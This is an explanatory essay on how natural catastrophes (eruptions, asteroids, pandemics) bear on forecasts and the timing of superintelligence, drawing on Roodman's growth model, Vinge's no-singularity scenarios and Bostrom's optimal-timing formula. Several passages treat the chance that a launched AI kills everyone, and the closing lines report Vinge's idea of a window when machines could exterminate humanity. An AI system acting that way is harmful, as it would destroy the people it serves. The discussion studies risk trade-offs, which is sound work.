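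Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the fixed-time model implausible. If humans had faced a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in 200 million. To believe humans were that lucky, one must also believe they were even less likely to start science unusually early. Human history suggests that the timing of that start could vary a good deal. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only indirect evidence about when science could start, because it concerns art and tools.

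Other species provide a check on the bound that depends less on humans having been lucky. The highest cited estimate from mammal fossils corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the bound.

### Known hazards

The paper also lists how often particular disasters happen. The right-hand column converts these intervals into chances over 20 years.

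| Event | Average interval | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 years (an older estimate is 1.1 million) | 1 in 850 (or 1 in 55,000) |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 25,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 300,000 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 1.6 million |
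| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 5 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 8.5 million |

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed almost everyone in all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Large volcanic eruptions don't seem to do this. The most severe eruption of the last two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. An eruption of that size is therefore more likely to delay a singularity than to prevent one.

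Adding up the hazards one by one suggests, as the survival record does, that natural catastrophes are a minor part of existential risk. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at Oxford University, reports typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for existential risk from all causes this century. The most cautious upper bound on natural risk, 0.7 per cent, is at least 14 times smaller. Those totals are subjective, but natural risk would still be a minor part of the total even if they were several times too high.

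Human activity can make a natural hazard more dangerous than it was for our ancestors. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. We can't rule this out from the survival record, but we can use the record to estimate how much of the risk would have to come from modern conditions. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must argue that modern life has made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

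### Delay

Disasters that leave survivors who can rebuild are far more common than ones that kill everyone. Five widely recognized pandemics have occurred since 1900, in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or about one every 25 years. The solar storm of 1859, one of the strongest on record, disrupted telegraph systems, and a similar one today could damage power grids. Too few storms on that scale have occurred since then to estimate their rate precisely.

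Frequent small delays can add up to more than rare long ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a great eruption would set AI research back by 50 years and a pandemic by six months. Over 20 years, eruptions would cause an average delay of about three weeks, and pandemics about five months. Neither average describes a likely future. There would almost certainly be no great eruption, and so no delay from one.

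A trend already includes the effects of smaller catastrophes, so a forecaster who extends it should make a separate allowance only for the rare ones. For example, Thorstad's transistor counts cover the first two years of Covid-19, but no eruption as large as the one 74,000 years ago and no solar storm like the one in 1859.

A single earthquake could delay AI progress worldwide, because most of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where large earthquakes are common, and a chip factory takes years to build. The effect would be gradual, since existing data centres would keep running.

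The same earthquake could change who gets to superintelligence first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead and puts any lead at a few months. A developer that got no new chips for six months could therefore lose first place, even if a rival reached superintelligence on the same date the developer would have. Bostrom also hopes that a leading developer might use its lead for extra safety work. A disaster that removed the lead would remove that opportunity, while one that delayed the rivals would give the leader more time. Natural disasters strike developers regardless of how careful they are, so a forecaster has no general reason to expect either result.

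### Shocks in the history of growth

Kurzweil points out that computing kept growing through wars and depressions, which suggests that shocks of that size don't stop it. But the wars also gave governments reasons to pay for better computers, such as breaking codes, while a volcanic winter that ruined harvests around the world would give them more urgent things to pay for. The record is therefore good evidence about wars like those of the twentieth century but weak evidence about natural disasters larger than any since computers were invented.

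The world economy provides a much longer record. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), summarizes the model as follows:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

Here y is output, and s and B are constants. The term δ represents steady gains and losses, such as the wear of buildings and machines, and ε is a random shock at every moment. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, as in von Foerster's curve. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

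In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one simulation but was still finite in 5000 CE in others. He thinks of the downward shocks as "statistical Black Deaths", which could shift the take-off by thousands of years in a small early economy. Starting from 2019, when the economy was much larger, he estimated a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either side.

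The model's estimate of a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output will never go to infinity is too low to be right about the real world. An asteroid at least 5 km wide has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting Earth between 2019 and 2047. In the model, random shocks build up continuously, so no single event can wipe out the economy at once. Roodman also noted that his figures leave out the uncertainty about whether the equation is correct. He doesn't expect infinite output, but reads the result as a sign that growth could speed up greatly again, most plausibly through AI.

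The equation is more useful for estimating delay. If we leave out δ and the random shocks, the time left until output goes to infinity is proportional to y^(−B). If 28 years were left, losing a tenth of world output would add less than two years, losing half would add 13, and losing nine-tenths would add about 71. These figures are probably too high for a disaster that destroys buildings but spares knowledge, because survivors can rebuild a known technology faster than their ancestors invented it.

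The model's errors change the forecast about as much as a large disaster would. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than the model predicts from earlier history. At that pace, the simplified equation would leave about 50 years until the singularity rather than 28. The slowdown therefore delays the date by more than losing half the world's output would.

Roodman's random model gives no probability of collapse. He produced a collapse only in a separate simulation without random shocks, in which the economy's own growth used up natural resources and the economy then shrank rapidly. He thought the most likely large shocks would be human-made, such as nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, because they can happen within decades rather than over geological time. Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* describes a newer model with a scenario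 in which the world's population halves. The model's co-author Alessio Zaccone stressed that the scenario illustrates how sensitive population is to abrupt changes and is not a forecast.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Natural disasters matter much more if no singularity happens, because people would then be exposed to them for thousands of years. Vinge explored a future without a singularity in his 2007 talk, though he attributed its absence to bad software. In his scenario, engineers never learn to use increasingly powerful hardware well. Huge projects fail too badly for any amount of money to hide it, and a fault in an automatic control system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Demand for better hardware falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though hardware isn't near a physical limit. The singularity still hasn't happened by 2040,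 when its enthusiasts are living in old people's homes.

Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. He saw some comfort in it, because people might catch up with insights they had missed while technology was changing so fast. But the dangers of war, environmental damage and scarce resources would remain, without a superintelligence to help with them. He described three ways history might continue.

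In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes states back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), a policy in which each side deters attack by being able to destroy the other. The policy fails on one "bad afternoon". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk, the resulting war sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and the survivors gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter but thought the effects of an all-out war were very uncertain.

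In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and settles at around three billion, and everyone has a high standard of living. Education, hope and good communication make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Vinge recommended research into long, healthy lives, because people who might be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. He thought the species would probably become something greater over tens of thousands of years, even without a singularity.

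Nature plays the largest part in Vinge's scenario "The Wheel of Time". In it, even the best planning can't prevent every great disaster, whether caused by a changing Earth or by people's own technology. Civilization collapses or is set back, recovers, and is struck again. Archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become important for recovering lost tools and techniques. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such cycles would be, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. The scenario resembles Bostrom's recurrent collapse, which Bostrom thought would be hard to sustain forever.

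In his slides, Vinge calls the Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than the Golden Age, but he doesn't say whether it is also more plausible than nuclear war. Only the Long Now Foundation's summary reports that he thought it the most probable of the three. He was comparing futures without a singularity, though he still expected one.

The natural rates support Vinge's emphasis on time, because hazards that barely affect a forecast for 2045 could determine the outcome over the longer period he considers. At one eruption every 17,000 years, a civilization that lasted 50,000 years could expect about three. Over the same period, the chance of natural extinction would be about 44 per cent at a yearly rate of 1 in 87,000, but less than 6 per cent at 1 in 870,000.

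Vinge proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth as protection, which would also let people learn from many separate histories instead of one. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 when he spoke, and he wanted any large programme of human spaceflight to begin by making access to space at least ten times cheaper. He admitted that cheap launches would also be dangerous, because they are close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

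Six years later, Vinge (2013) still considered war a more urgent threat than nature. In *MADness*, he singled out great-power war as both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilization. He attributed surviving the twentieth century more to luck than to wisdom.

### The argument for haste

Some people turn the danger of natural disasters into a reason to build superintelligence quickly:

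1. Natural hazards threaten humanity every year.
2. A superintelligence could protect people from them.
3. Every year of delay therefore adds to the risk.

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as people stay in a particular condition. For example, if nobody tries to deflect asteroids, the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and waiting doesn't in itself increase it. The forum credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and treats AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. The argument for haste is that we should accept the step risk of AI to end the state risk from nature.

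For a long time, few people studied this trade-off. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had put much more effort into estimating when advanced AI would arrive than into working out which date would be safest. Bostrom analyzes the question mathematically in a 2026 paper. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying in the meantime.

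In the paper's simplest timing model, people face a yearly risk of death m₀ before superintelligence and a lower risk m₁ after a successful launch. If they launched today, the AI would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety research reduces that probability at a continuous rate r. The delay t* that maximizes life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Bostrom set m₀ at 1 in 40, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. He thus assumed that superintelligence would largely cure ageing.

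The same formula can be applied to natural hazards alone. If m₀ is the yearly risk of extinction and a superintelligence would remove it completely, m₁ is zero and t* is the delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival. The table is based on a 20 per cent risk from launching today, with safety research reducing the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Risk that superintelligence would remove | Yearly rate | Best delay |
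|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death, on Bostrom's figures | 1 in 40 | 8 months |
| Human-made extinction (invented rate) | 1 in 1,000 | 29 years |
| Natural extinction, cautious bound | 1 in 14,000 | 54 years |
| Natural extinction, modern-human record | 1 in 87,000 | 71 years |
| Natural extinction, genus *Homo* record | 1 in 870,000 | 93 years |

Bostrom's case for speed therefore depends mostly on ordinary illness and ageing, which he points out are among the causes of 170,000 deaths a day. If natural catastrophes were the only reason to hurry, waiting for decades would be justified. At the best launch date in the third row, safety research would have reduced the AI risk to 0.07 per cent. Even if research reduced the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best launch date would come when the risk had fallen to about 0.7 per cent.

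A simpler comparison gives the same result. A century's delay adds at most 0.7 percentage points of natural extinction risk, so waiting would be safer if it reduced the risk from AI by even one percentage point and nothing else went wrong in the meantime. But Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or leaving the world exposed to dangers from existing AI.

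Human-made risks strengthen the case for launching AI sooner because they are much larger than natural ones. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. With the safety progress assumed in the table, the best launch date would carry a 3 per cent AI risk only if the background danger were about 0.3 per cent a year. That is more than 40 times the cautious bound for natural extinction, so the danger would have to come from wars, engineered diseases or other human causes.

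Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose interests count. His paper considers only people who are already alive. He calculated that launching immediately would increase their average life expectancy as long as the risk of AI killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect. This calculation treats a death from old age and the end of humanity in the same way. The difference is large for someone who cares about future generations, because humanity continues after ordinary deaths.

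In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may form part of a more complete view, and that he does not claim they are the only correct standard. He had planned to analyse existential risk as well but left that for future work. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

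People can also reduce natural risks without superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute suggested mapping more large asteroids and keeping a staffed underground refuge with supplies for a decade or more. A refuge could help a small population survive eruptions, impacts, plagues and nuclear winters. This addresses the argument from natural hazards, but not Bostrom's argument from ordinary death, because a refuge would not prevent ageing.

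Natural hazards are still a good reason to develop strong protection eventually. Without it, at a constant extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have only about an even chance of lasting another 10,000 years. But delaying it by 50 years would expose humanity to a total risk of less than 0.4 per cent.

### Whether a good outcome would be safe

A good singularity would not automatically end the danger from nature. Someone with the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom assumes would live through far more natural events than people do now. If nobody reduced the hazards, the chance of extinction from natural causes in that time would be about 10 per cent at the cautious bound and 1.6 per cent at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000.

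A superintelligence could probably deflect asteroids and spread civilization to several worlds, so that one eruption or impact could not destroy all of it. Spreading out gives less protection against disasters that cover large regions of space. A nearby supernova might harm several settlements in the same planetary system. Vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the nature of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, might leave no refuge, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that it happens less than once in a billion years.

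A new kind of civilization might also have new weaknesses. Solar storms did no known harm to hunter-gatherers but could be disastrous for minds that run on computers and depend on a power grid. The bound from 200,000 years of human survival applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so it can't show that such a civilization would be safe. Vinge thought that superintelligent machines would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, because people can function without massive connectivity. He told an interviewer that there might be about four hours when the machines could exterminate humanity but weren't yet that wise.
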